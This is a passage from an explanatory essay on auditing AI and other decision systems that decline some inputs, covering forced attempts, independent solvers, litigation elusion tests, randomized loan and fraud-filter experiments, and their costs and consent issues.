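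Gemma's decisions also depended on something the researchers could not identify. Its internal activity during the forced run predicted which questions it would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for question difficulty, question content and both kinds of confidence. If this factor also affects accuracy, it acts as a hidden feature.

### The delegate game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a game in which declining a question passes it to a teammate. Each model first took a baseline test in which it was supposed to answer every question. In the game, it could answer each question or delegate it, and its goal was to maximise the team's number of right answers. The prompt showed how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions, so the model could estimate the teammate's accuracy.

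Ackerman tested 17 models on multiple-choice and short-answer questions about science and general knowledge. The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game. A model might delegate questions based on visible features such as length or topic, so Ackerman calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part those features can explain. Many models had a correlation significantly above zero, but the highest was 0.3.

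For comparison, suppose a model attempts half of all questions and gets half of all questions right. If it got 65% of its attempted questions right and 35% of its declined ones, the plain correlation would be 0.3. The estimates for GPT-4o in the previous experiment, 69.1% and 59.5%, correspond to only about 0.1.

A low correlation could mean that a model has poor information about its own accuracy, or that it has better information and doesn't use it. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's baseline answer probabilities, which is high when no answer stands out. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so the decisions followed the model's uncertainty more closely than its actual errors.

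Many models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, despite doing better than average on them. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better partner would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions. Ackerman concludes that recent models have at least a rudimentary ability to detect and act on their own confidence, but that it is limited and depends on context. The newest models in the study date from August 2025.

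The game shows why an auditor needs to know what happens to a declined input. The best policy is for a model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than its teammate. If it has an 80% chance of getting a question right, it should delegate to a teammate who gets 90% right but answer if the teammate gets 40% right. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates. A model's accuracy on declined inputs could therefore rise when the operator hires a better reviewer, even if the model hasn't changed.

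The baseline has two weaknesses as a set of forced attempts. Models sometimes refused short-answer questions even in the baseline, and Ackerman left those questions out of the analysis. Also, on questions that models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time, so a forced answer may differ from what a model would have answered on another occasion. The average can still be accurate if about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

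### Differences between current models

Current models differ widely in how often they decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain. One version included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Each model took both versions three times.

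When the right answer was available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and its newer model Astra on 63.0%. Wilcox and colleagues report accuracy on attempted questions only for the versions with and without a right answer combined, but their other figures allow a separate estimate for each. Of all Astra's responses, 54.1% were either right answers or abstentions when no right answer was available. Those abstentions made up about 37.1%, leaving 17.0% that were right answers. Since half of all responses were to the version with a right answer, Astra got about 34% of those questions right. It attempted only 37% of them, so its accuracy on attempted questions was about 92%.

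The table gives the results of this calculation for questions where the right answer was available. The final column shows the possible range of overall accuracy if the models never declined.

| Model | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted | Possible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 60% | 57–63% |
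| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 59% | 56–62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 70% | 45–81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 68% | 40–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 59% | 31–79% |
| Astra | 63.0% | 92% | 34–97% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same accuracy on the questions they attempted, but Sonnet attempted only about half of the test and Sol nearly all of it. If neither could decline, Sonnet could be anywhere from 21 points better to 27 points worse. Astra is probably far better than Sol, but the record does not prove it. To match Sol overall, Astra would have to correctly answer about 37% of the questions it declined, while random guessing would get 25% right. Forcing Astra to attempt those questions, about 122 in each trial, would settle which of the two is better on this test.

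The benchmark is small, uses a single prompt and covers one field. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so an unknown share may have faulty answers. These problems limit what the test can show about the models' knowledge of the Arctic. They matter less for comparing how often the models declined, because every model had the same questions and instructions.

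### Questions with no right answer

The second version of the Arctic test shows a problem with forcing attempts at unanswerable questions. Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions whose right answer had been removed, and abstentions on these questions made up about 54% of all its abstentions. If an auditor drew at random from all its abstentions and made Astra choose one of the four answers, Astra could get at most 46% right on average, even if it knew every answer.

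Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only about 5 points on average. After correction for the number of models tested, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Because the models abstained at such similar rates on answerable and unanswerable questions, an auditor has to examine the questions to find the unanswerable ones. For the Arctic questions, the auditor could instead drop the options and ask for a written answer, since the research paper each question came from still contains the answer.

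That remedy does not work when a question has no answer in any form. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on several types of unanswerable question. Wilcox and colleagues cite its finding that training models to reason can make them more likely to attempt a solution. Such a model would have high coverage on these questions, and forced attempts would reveal nothing about their difficulty.

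### How wording changes abstention

A model may also decline different questions when the wording of a prompt changes. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* with four models that anyone can run. Each model first answered questions from memory. The researchers kept the questions it got wrong and asked them again with passages of text. In some conditions, they also put the model's earlier wrong answer into the conversation.

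In one condition, the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer, and a user claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b abstained 41.3 percentage points more often in this condition than with the same passages and no wrong answer in the conversation. Abstention rose by 21.1 points for Qwen3.5 and hardly changed for Gemma 4 and Nemotron. But when the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier statement by the model itself, Gemma 4's abstention fell by 31.9 points.

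Pagadala and colleagues caution that the rise may not be a response to pressure from the user. The insisting message differed from the others in its speaker, its wording and its request for confirmation, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A model that could not confirm the claim from the passages might say so, and the researchers would count that as an abstention.

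Gemma's extra answers show the danger of a leading prompt. It had abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the researchers added a confident wrong answer, Gemma answered 191 of those questions, all incorrectly, and in 160 cases it repeated the wrong answer from the prompt. These errors are weak evidence about Gemma's ability, since the researchers had selected questions it got wrong from memory and supplied passages without the answer. But an auditor who included a suggested answer in the instructions for a forced attempt could get similarly misleading results.

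Wording can also make a model decline questions it can answer. When the passages contained the answer, gpt-oss got 468 questions right with no earlier answer in the conversation. When the user insisted, it abstained on 34 of those.

The same instruction can also affect two models very differently. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Differences in coverage between models may therefore partly reflect how each responds to a particular phrase, which an auditor can check by repeating the test with several wordings.

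### Runs that end without an answer

Removing the option to decline does not guarantee an answer. In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues let Nemotron search a collection of documents before answering. They put the decisive passage in its prompt from the start, so it did not need to search, but in 19 of 51 runs it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. When the researchers then took away the search tool and asked for a final answer, Nemotron returned no text.

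The scoring program could read an answer from Nemotron in only 26 of the 51 runs, and 21 of those answers were right. Nemotron's accuracy was therefore 81% if the auditor ignores the other runs and 41% if they count as wrong. Formatting caused some of the difference, because the program rejected answers in bold type. Accepting those answers raises the number of right answers from 21 to 25, or 49% of all runs.

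In a separate test with the same questions and passages but no search tool, Nemotron got 93 of 104 right (89%). Other settings may have differed too, but the result suggests that the model could have answered most of the questions it left blank. An auditor who counted each blank as a wrong answer would have mistaken a failure to stop searching for a lack of ability. Pagadala and colleagues recommend reporting abstentions and unfinished runs separately, as shares of all runs.

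## Having independent solvers attempt the declined inputs

An auditor can't always make a system attempt the inputs it declined. The vendor may refuse access, the operator may have replaced the model, or the system may return nothing when forced, as Nemotron sometimes did. The auditor can instead give the declined inputs to *independent solvers*, people or other systems with no stake in the audited system's score. Their results measure how hard the inputs are for those solvers, but the inputs may be much easier or harder for the audited system.

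### A mixed and blinded sample

The auditor draws one random sample from the inputs the system declined, as for a forced attempt, and another from the inputs it attempted. The auditor then removes any sign of which inputs the system declined, shuffles the two samples together, and has the solvers attempt every input without an option to decline.

The solvers' accuracy on the attempted inputs provides a baseline for their accuracy on the declined ones. Suppose clerks read 92% of the declined forms correctly. The declined forms are harder for clerks too only if they do better on the forms the system attempted, reading, say, 98% correctly. By the normal approximation, an auditor needs about 203 forms of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

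Blinding matters because solvers may treat an input differently if they know the system declined it. A clerk might give up sooner on a form that the software declined, or spend longer on it. Either reaction would create a difference between the samples that has nothing to do with the forms.

### Easy for one solver and hard for another

In the running example, the auditor draws 200 declined forms and the system gets 160 right when forced to attempt them. Suppose a clerk reads the same 200 forms and gets 184 right.

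| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right when forced | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| System wrong when forced | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The clerk succeeds on 34 forms that the system fails on, perhaps by recognising a local street name from a few letters. The system succeeds on 10 forms that the clerk fails on, perhaps because it can detect very faint ink. An auditor who has only the clerk's results sees only the bottom row. Using the clerk's 92% in the accuracy identity gives an overall accuracy of 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.92 = 93.8%, instead of the correct estimate of 89%.

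The forms therefore have an average difficulty of about 8% for the clerk and 20% for the system. Even if the two averages were equal, the clerk and the system could fail on different forms. The clerk's results still help decide who should handle the declined forms. They are weaker evidence about why the system declined them, because even how difficult a question was for GPT-4o poorly predicted whether it would abstain.

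### A sibling model as the solver

An experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) comes close to this design, although its purpose was to train models to abstain. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. By the same calculation as for examinees, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 91% when λ is 10.

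The researchers trained a separate model for each penalty, starting from a shared checkpoint. They also trained a sibling with λ = 0, which lost nothing by guessing and almost never abstained. For each penalised model, they found the problems it abstained on in at least half of 16 runs and checked how the sibling had done on those problems.

One set of models worked on 2,538 difficult competition problems from the MATH collection. Another set, based on a smaller model, trained on medical examination questions from MedMCQA. The researchers tested these models on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on 1,273 longer clinical questions from MedQA, which none of them had trained on. The last column below gives the average reward, under each penalty, for answering the declined problems as the sibling did.

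| Test (sibling's accuracy on all problems) | λ | Problems declined | Sibling right | Sibling wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (88.5%) | 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 65.1% | −0.32 |
| | 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 57.7% | −0.74 |
| | 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 44.6% | −1.68 |
| | 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 24.6% | −1.71 |
| MedMCQA (50.1%) | 1 | 2,020 | 37.6% | 62.3% | −0.25 |
| | 2 | 3,448 | 43.6% | 56.4% | −0.69 |
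| | 5 | 3,958 | 47.6% | 52.4% | −2.14 |
| MedQA (52.5%) | 1 | 292 | 36.0% | 64.0% | −0.28 |
| | 2 | 985 | 45.3% | 54.7% | −0.64 |
| | 5 | 1,229 | 51.0% | 49.0% | −1.94 |

The sibling did worse on every set of declined problems than on the test as a whole, so the penalised models were not declining at random. On MATH, the gap was 55 percentage points at λ = 1 and 13 points at λ = 10. The gap shrank partly because a model that declines more problems must decline some easier ones too. At λ = 5, the medical model declined 95% of the MedMCQA questions, so the sibling's accuracy on those questions had to be close to its overall accuracy.

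The sibling solved a third of the MATH problems declined at λ = 1 and three quarters of those declined at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that abstaining was still the better choice, because the average reward for answering was negative in every row. At λ = 10, for example, right answers on 75.2% of the problems earn an average of 0.752 points per problem, and wrong answers on 24.6% lose 2.46.

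Between λ = 5 and λ = 10, the number of declined MATH problems rose by 557. If all the problems declined at λ = 5 were also declined at λ = 10, the sibling got about 87% of the added problems right, almost as high as its accuracy on the whole test. But 87% is below the 91% needed for answering to be better than declining.

A declined set with a negative average can still include problems that the sibling nearly always solves, so some of the abstentions may not have been worthwhile. In a related experiment with logic puzzles, the model trained at λ = 10 abstained in 71.9% of runs on one puzzle that the sibling solved every time.

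The scoring program also marked some right answers wrong because of their notation. These made up 10.2% of the sibling's answers marked wrong on MATH. If the same share applied to the declined problems, the sibling's accuracy would rise from 33.6% to about 40% at λ = 1 and from 75.2% to about 78% at λ = 10. Abstaining would still score higher on average than answering in both cases.

The main limitation for an auditor is that these results come from the sibling rather than the λ = 10 model. Training with a penalty may have changed both when a model abstains and how well it solves problems. To measure the λ = 10 model's own accuracy on the 878 problems, the researchers would have had to remove its option to abstain.

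Independent solvers should not be able to decline, as another part of the study shows. The researchers gave the MATH problems that the λ = 10 model declined to the λ = 5 model, which could also abstain. It answered about 65% of them and got 88% of those answers right. An auditor who used that 88% as the accuracy on all the declined problems would repeat the original mistake of scoring only the inputs a solver chose to attempt.

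### Placing solvers and inputs on one scale

With results from many solvers, an auditor can estimate difficulty on a common scale. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, does this by giving each solver an ability, θ, and each input a difficulty parameter, b. In the one-parameter version, the probability that a solver gets an input right is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A solver whose ability equals the input's parameter b has a 50% chance of success. If ability is 1 higher, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 73%, and if it is 1 lower, the chance is 27%. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and b, so b does not give a probability without a particular solver's ability. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, such as the average b, as well as find the abilities and values of b that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

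*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) fits a two-parameter item response theory model to existing results from many language models, then uses it to choose suitable test questions for each new model. METR uses a similar curve to estimate time horizons, with task length in place of the difficulty parameter b.

An auditor could use the scale to predict how the audited system would do on its declined inputs. Rearranging the formula gives

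θ − b = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Suppose, for simplicity, that the forms within each group, attempted or declined, are equally hard. The clerks' 98% accuracy on attempted forms corresponds to a difference of 3.89, and their 92% on declined forms to 2.44. The declined forms are therefore 1.45 higher on the scale. The system's 95% accuracy on attempted forms corresponds to 2.94. Subtracting 1.45 leaves 1.49, which corresponds to 82% accuracy on declined forms, close to the 80% from forced attempts.

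The prediction is close here because the invented figures happen to fit the model. If clerks could read smudged forms as easily as legible ones, the model would give the attempted and declined forms the same parameter and predict 95% accuracy on the declined forms. Case-mix adjustment makes the same error. The one-parameter model assumes that inputs have the same order of difficulty for every solver, so it can't represent a feature that causes trouble only for the audited system. Adding more clerks would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

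### Solver errors, shared blind spots and unequal information

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows the right answers. When nobody does, the auditor may have to treat the solvers' answers as correct, and solver errors then distort the system's score. In the table of 200 forms, the clerk and the system are both right on 150 and both wrong on 6. The system's true accuracy on the sample is 80%, but scoring it by its agreement with the clerk gives between 75% and 78%, depending on how often they make the same mistake on those 6.

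Shared mistakes instead raise the score. Suppose the system gives the same wrong reading as the clerk on all 16 forms that the clerk misreads. The two would agree on 160 + 16 = 176 forms, and the system would appear to be 88% accurate. This is a particular risk when an auditor uses another language model as the solver, because models with similar training data may make similar mistakes.

More solvers help only if their errors are independent. If three clerks each read 92% of forms correctly and make independent errors, at least two of them will be right on 98% of forms. But if 5% of the forms mislead every clerk, a majority vote can't be right on more than 95% of forms, however many clerks vote. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from expert decisions where the experts appear consistent. It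 warns that consistency can come from shared mistakes or biases, and that observed data alone can't rule this out. An auditor can look for shared errors by including some inputs whose answers are known from another source.

Solvers may also have different information from the audited system. A clerk with the original paper form may succeed where software with a compressed scan fails, while a solver who receives only a user's last message may fail on a question that the earlier conversation would have made easy. The auditor can measure this effect by randomly assigning solvers to receive either exactly what the system received or the fuller version. The assignment needs to be random because experts in ordinary work often see different cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of child-abuse hotline workers, whose weekend and night calls may differ from their colleagues' calls.

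### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers already use a similar check on documents that software has set aside. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents that are responsive, meaning they match the other side's requests. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions and excludes documents it predicts are not responsive, so nobody has to read them.

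In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the documents excluded by review software to estimate how many are responsive. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from a professional association for electronic discovery, describes the sample as drawn from all documents not intended for production or human review. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to document-review software, calls the result the "error rate of the discard pile". The lawyers supply missing answers as independent solvers do, although the software, unlike a system that declines an input, has made a prediction about each excluded document.

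A review with a low elusion rate can still miss many responsive documents. If 2% of 850,000 excluded documents are responsive, the review has missed 17,000. How large a share that is depends on how many it found. The usual measure is *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the review identified.

A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, required a fuller check. A party using technology-assisted review had to draw 500 documents that the review had marked responsive, 500 that human reviewers had marked non-responsive and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then had to judge all 3,000, mixed together with no sign of their source or earlier coding.

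Suppose the lawyer's results are as follows:

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Marked non-responsive by reviewers | 50,000 | 25 of 500 | 2,500 |
| Excluded by software | 850,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 17,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000/(90,000 + 2,500 + 17,000) = 82%. If the party sampled only the excluded documents and assumed its reviewers made no mistakes, it would calculate 100,000/117,000 = 85%. ACEDS also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

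The order describes recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely duplicated what the review had found. An auditor of an AI system could likewise count the errors on declined inputs and examine what they were.

Blinding did not make the lawyer fully independent. The party under scrutiny ran the check, and the order allowed it to use a lawyer who had worked on the original review. That lawyer might repeat an earlier mistake even without knowing how anyone had coded the document. As a safeguard, the party had to give the other side a table of all 3,000 decisions and copies of the responsive documents it had missed, except privileged ones.

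### Expert judgements of outcomes nobody observed

A lawyer can still read a document that software excluded, but some missing outcomes can never be observed. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. Counting every such death as proof that the patient could not have recovered would make the doctors' predictions right by definition.

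In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients at one centre. Of these, 620 had a good outcome, meaning they regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital. Another 1,431 had uncertain outcomes because they had died after withdrawal of life support, or after organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers asked experts to estimate these uncertain outcomes. The recovery rate would be 26% if they were all bad and 86% if they were all good.

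Groups of three or four experts reviewed each uncertain case, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of a good outcome if treatment had continued, using a seven-step scale from no chance to more than 50%. The 38 experts made 4,381 estimates in a combined 1,032 hours, or about 40 minutes per case.

| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Cases | Share |
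|---|---|---|
| All below 1% | 518 | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, others at least 1% | 686 | 47.9% |
| All at least 1% | 227 | 15.9% |

So the experts disagreed about the 1% threshold in almost half of the cases. To test their judgement, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no expert put the chance at 25% or less. When experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, the median change in their estimates was zero.

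These checks show that the experts could recognise patients with good prospects and gave fairly stable estimates, but not whether a patient they gave less than a 1% chance really had so little. The experts also knew that the patients with uncertain outcomes had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had trained in a setting where withdrawal of treatment hides many mistakes, so they may share the blind spots of the doctors who made the original decisions.

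Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these judgements to evaluate prediction models in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Their dataset included 1,429 uncertain cases with three to five expert estimates each. They measured accuracy only on patients with known outcomes, and agreement with the experts on the uncertain cases. Models that were similarly good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the uncertain cases. Training the researchers' own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

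Shen and colleagues do not treat the expert estimates as the truth. An auditor who relies on such judgements should also report scores based on them separately from scores based on known answers, because a combined accuracy figure would hide how much of it depended on opinion.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

An analyst can sometimes learn about missing outcomes without asking for new judgements. A defendant whom one judge jails might have gone free under a more lenient one. If courts assign cases at random, the two judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judge's extra releases provide information about people the strict judge would have jailed.

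Suppose the strict judge releases 60% of defendants and the lenient judge releases 80%. Among all defendants assigned to each judge, 57% are released and return to court under the strict judge, compared with 74% under the lenient one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus others, the return rate among those others is

(0.74 − 0.57) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 85%

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of comparison:

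- Decision-makers differ in how often they release similar defendants.
- Assignment is unrelated to the defendants' hidden features and outcomes, after allowing for the recorded features.
- The choice of judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release.
- Every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

Random assignment makes the second assumption plausible, but the four assumptions are not enough to determine the return rate for all defendants. Chen and colleagues show that the formula gives that rate only if, among defendants with the same recorded features, the difference between the judges' release decisions is also unrelated to the defendants' chances of returning. This is unlikely if the lenient judge's extra releases are mainly riskier defendants. Without that assumption, the lenient judge's record only limits the overall return rate to between 74% and 94%,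 because the outcomes of the remaining 20% of defendants are unknown.

An operator could make the same comparison with two versions of the form reader that use the same model but different confidence thresholds. If the operator sent forms to the versions at random and got the percentages above, the model's accuracy on forms that only the lower-threshold version attempted would be 85%. The method wouldn't work with two different models, because a right answer from one doesn't show that the other would have been right. The auditor would still have to force attempts to measure accuracy on the 20% of forms that both versions decline.

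## What forced attempts cost and whom they can harm

A forced attempt can cost a few cents or leave someone with a debt they can't repay, depending mainly on whether the auditor can score the system's answer without anyone acting on it.

When a form reader declines a smudged form, the correct reading doesn't depend on what the system does next. The auditor can therefore score the system's forced reading and discard it, while a clerk processes the form as usual. This is a *shadow attempt*, a forced attempt whose output the auditor scores but nobody acts on, so a misreading harms nobody. Shadow attempts also work for image labels and factual questions.

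Nobody can look up whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, because repayment can happen only after a lender has paid out the money. If the applicant defaults, the lender loses money and the applicant is left in debt. Medical tests are an intermediate case. A patient has a blood sodium level whether or not a doctor measures it, but measuring it requires a blood sample.

### The cost of a draw

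If the auditor forces n attempts, the expected cost is

n × (cost of running + cost of scoring + probability of failure × loss per failure)

The loss per failure is zero for a shadow attempt. Suppose the auditor draws 200 declined forms, and each costs 5 cents to run and $3 of a clerk's time to score. The whole draw costs $610.

Suppose a lender makes 200 loans of $1,000 to applicants it would normally reject. If 30% of them default and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, it loses 200 × 0.30 × $600 = $36,000. If the other 140 borrowers each pay $100 in interest, the net cost falls to $22,000.

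Precision is also more expensive when failures cost money. The 200 loans estimate the default rate with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many attempts, which would raise loan losses to $144,000 but the cost of the forms to only $2,440.

The expected cost can mislead operators when failures are rare but severe. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss from 200 attempts is $200,000. Yet about 82% of audits of that size would cause no loss, so an operator could run several and wrongly conclude that they were cheap.

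### Loans to rejected applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes an experiment with a South African lender that made small, expensive loans to working people. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 first-time applicants and rejected 1,492. They labelled 705 of the rejected applicants as egregious risks, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit history, and the experiment excluded them. The other 787 were marginal. A computer randomly marked some of these for approval, with a 50% chance for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

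The computer marked 325 applicants, but the officers made loans to only 172 of them (53%). Management had told the officers to follow the computer, but their pay depended partly on how well their loans performed, so they had a reason to refuse risky applicants. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the 172 loans, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved in the normal way.

The lender appears to have made money from the experiment. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per marginal loan after staff costs, or about $5,500 in total, though they call the amounts speculative. The standard loan had an annual interest rate of 200%, so the lender could profit even though only 71.5% of the loans were repaid in full. That repayment rate may be higher than the rate for all marginal applicants, because the officers chose which of the marked applicants got loans.

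*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally.

This design removes the option to decline in advance, so the accuracy identity gives an estimate for the applicants Monedo would have rejected. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. At those rates, between 73% and 84% of the rejected applicants would have fallen behind. (The data set contains more accepted than rejected applications, but it can't reflect the usual acceptance rate. A rate of 69%, as the counts suggest, would imply that more than 100% of rejected applicants fell behind.)

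Kozodoi and colleagues use illustrative figures for small loans that give a rough estimate of the cost. They assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, and that the lender recovers half of what a defaulting borrower owes. With 66% defaulting, the lender would lose an average of about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 on all 1,967. This estimate is probably too high, because the same assumptions would have Monedo losing about $21 on each of its ordinary loans, and because Monedo would have made some of the random loans anyway.

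### Payments that a fraud filter would block

Payment companies can run the check continuously and at a much smaller cost per attempt. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2018, explains how the payment company Stripe does this. Stripe's software gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. A cardholder can't dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe would not learn which blocked payments were fraudulent. It therefore lets through a small random share of the high-scoring payments.

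In the simplest version, Stripe lets through 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. In Manapat's invented example, the software would block 100,000 payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are legitimate.

Manapat prefers to let through a smaller share of payments as the fraud score rises, down to perhaps 1 in 10,000 at the top of the scale. Most of the cost then comes from doubtful cases rather than obvious fraud. But a single payment can then represent 10,000 others in the estimates. When Stripe calculated its results over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

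He also imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. If 80% of the released payments are fraudulent and each of those loses $50, the cost formula gives an average of $40 per released payment, so the budget covers 250 payments. That is enough to estimate the fraud rate to within about 5 points. Releasing all 5,000 would cost $200,000.

Repeated attempts can make the check more dangerous than the probability of a single draw suggests. A fraudster whose payment fails may try again, and if each try had a separate 5% chance of success, ten tries would give him about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Manapat recommends making a single decision to allow or block each payment session. He recommends this because the calculation requires independent events, but the rule also stops a fraudster from getting extra chances within a session.

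### Blood tests that software advises against

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) propose a version in which the patient gets the care a doctor had already planned. They trained three models on Stanford medical records to predict whether a blood test would give an abnormal result. When a model predicted the result with near certainty, the software would recommend that the doctor not order the test.

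If doctors followed this advice, the hospital would have results only for the tests that were hard for the model to predict. The model would then look worse than it was, which is the opposite of the usual problem with declined inputs. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal result higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In their simulation, the observed AUROC was up to 20% too low. An error like this could lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

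The researchers propose withholding the advice at random, for example in 5% of the cases where the software would give it. The doctor then orders the test as planned, and the analyst counts each of these results 20 times. In the simulation, this recovered the model's true performance at every setting, although the estimates varied more as the share of withheld advice fell. The researchers used past records and assumed that doctors always followed the advice, so the simulation doesn't show how the method would work in a hospital.

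The patient gives a blood sample that the software might have spared them, and the hospital pays for the test. An auditor who instead cancelled tests at random could leave a serious illness undetected. When an operator can choose what to randomise, returning some cases to ordinary care is usually safer than withholding it.

### Who bears the errors

Borrowers can gain or lose from a loan they would not otherwise have received. Karlan and Zinman surveyed the marginal applicants 6 to 12 months after they applied. Those the computer had marked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in their household. The average effect across all the survey's outcomes was positive, but a combined measure of depression and stress was worse by 0.15 standard deviations. J-PAL, a poverty research centre, notes in its summary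 that depression symptoms fell among men even though their perceived stress rose.

These averages don't rule out serious harm to some borrowers. Someone who failed to repay could face calls from debt collectors, a court summons and deductions from wages. A cost calculation that includes only the lender's losses omits these harms.

Forced attempts may cost third parties money, even if they didn't agree to the check. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the merchant must return the money and may already have shipped the goods. A payment company that releases suspicious payments to test its own software could compensate merchants for the resulting losses.

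Users can also be worse off if they receive a forced answer instead of a referral. In the earlier example of 200 declined forms, using the system's answers would produce 40 errors, while using the clerk's would produce 16. If the auditor runs shadow attempts and the operator still uses the clerk's answers, the check adds no errors. With a language model, the auditor can run a copy on a logged question and never show the user the result.

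A shadow attempt can still affect privacy, because the auditor must keep the input and someone may have to read it. Kozodoi and colleagues raise this concern about lenders, who would need to store data on people they had rejected. An auditor can reduce the risk by removing names before scoring and deleting the inputs afterwards.

Not forcing attempts can also cause harm. In Manapat's example, 1,000 of the 5,000 released payments were legitimate purchases that the software would have blocked. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical data sets that record untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often than men. The missing tests would then seem to confirm that the women were healthy.

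### Consent and review

The South African lender did not tell applicants that a computer had randomly marked some of them for approval. They accepted loans on the usual terms for new customers without agreeing to be in an experiment. The survey firm didn't know about the experiment either, and its consent form described an ordinary household survey.

This secrecy had a scientific purpose, because applicants who knew why they got a loan might have repaid or answered the survey differently. The experiment also didn't deny a loan to anyone who would normally have qualified. But loan officers had judged these applicants unlikely to repay, and the applicants might have wanted to know that before borrowing at 200% a year.

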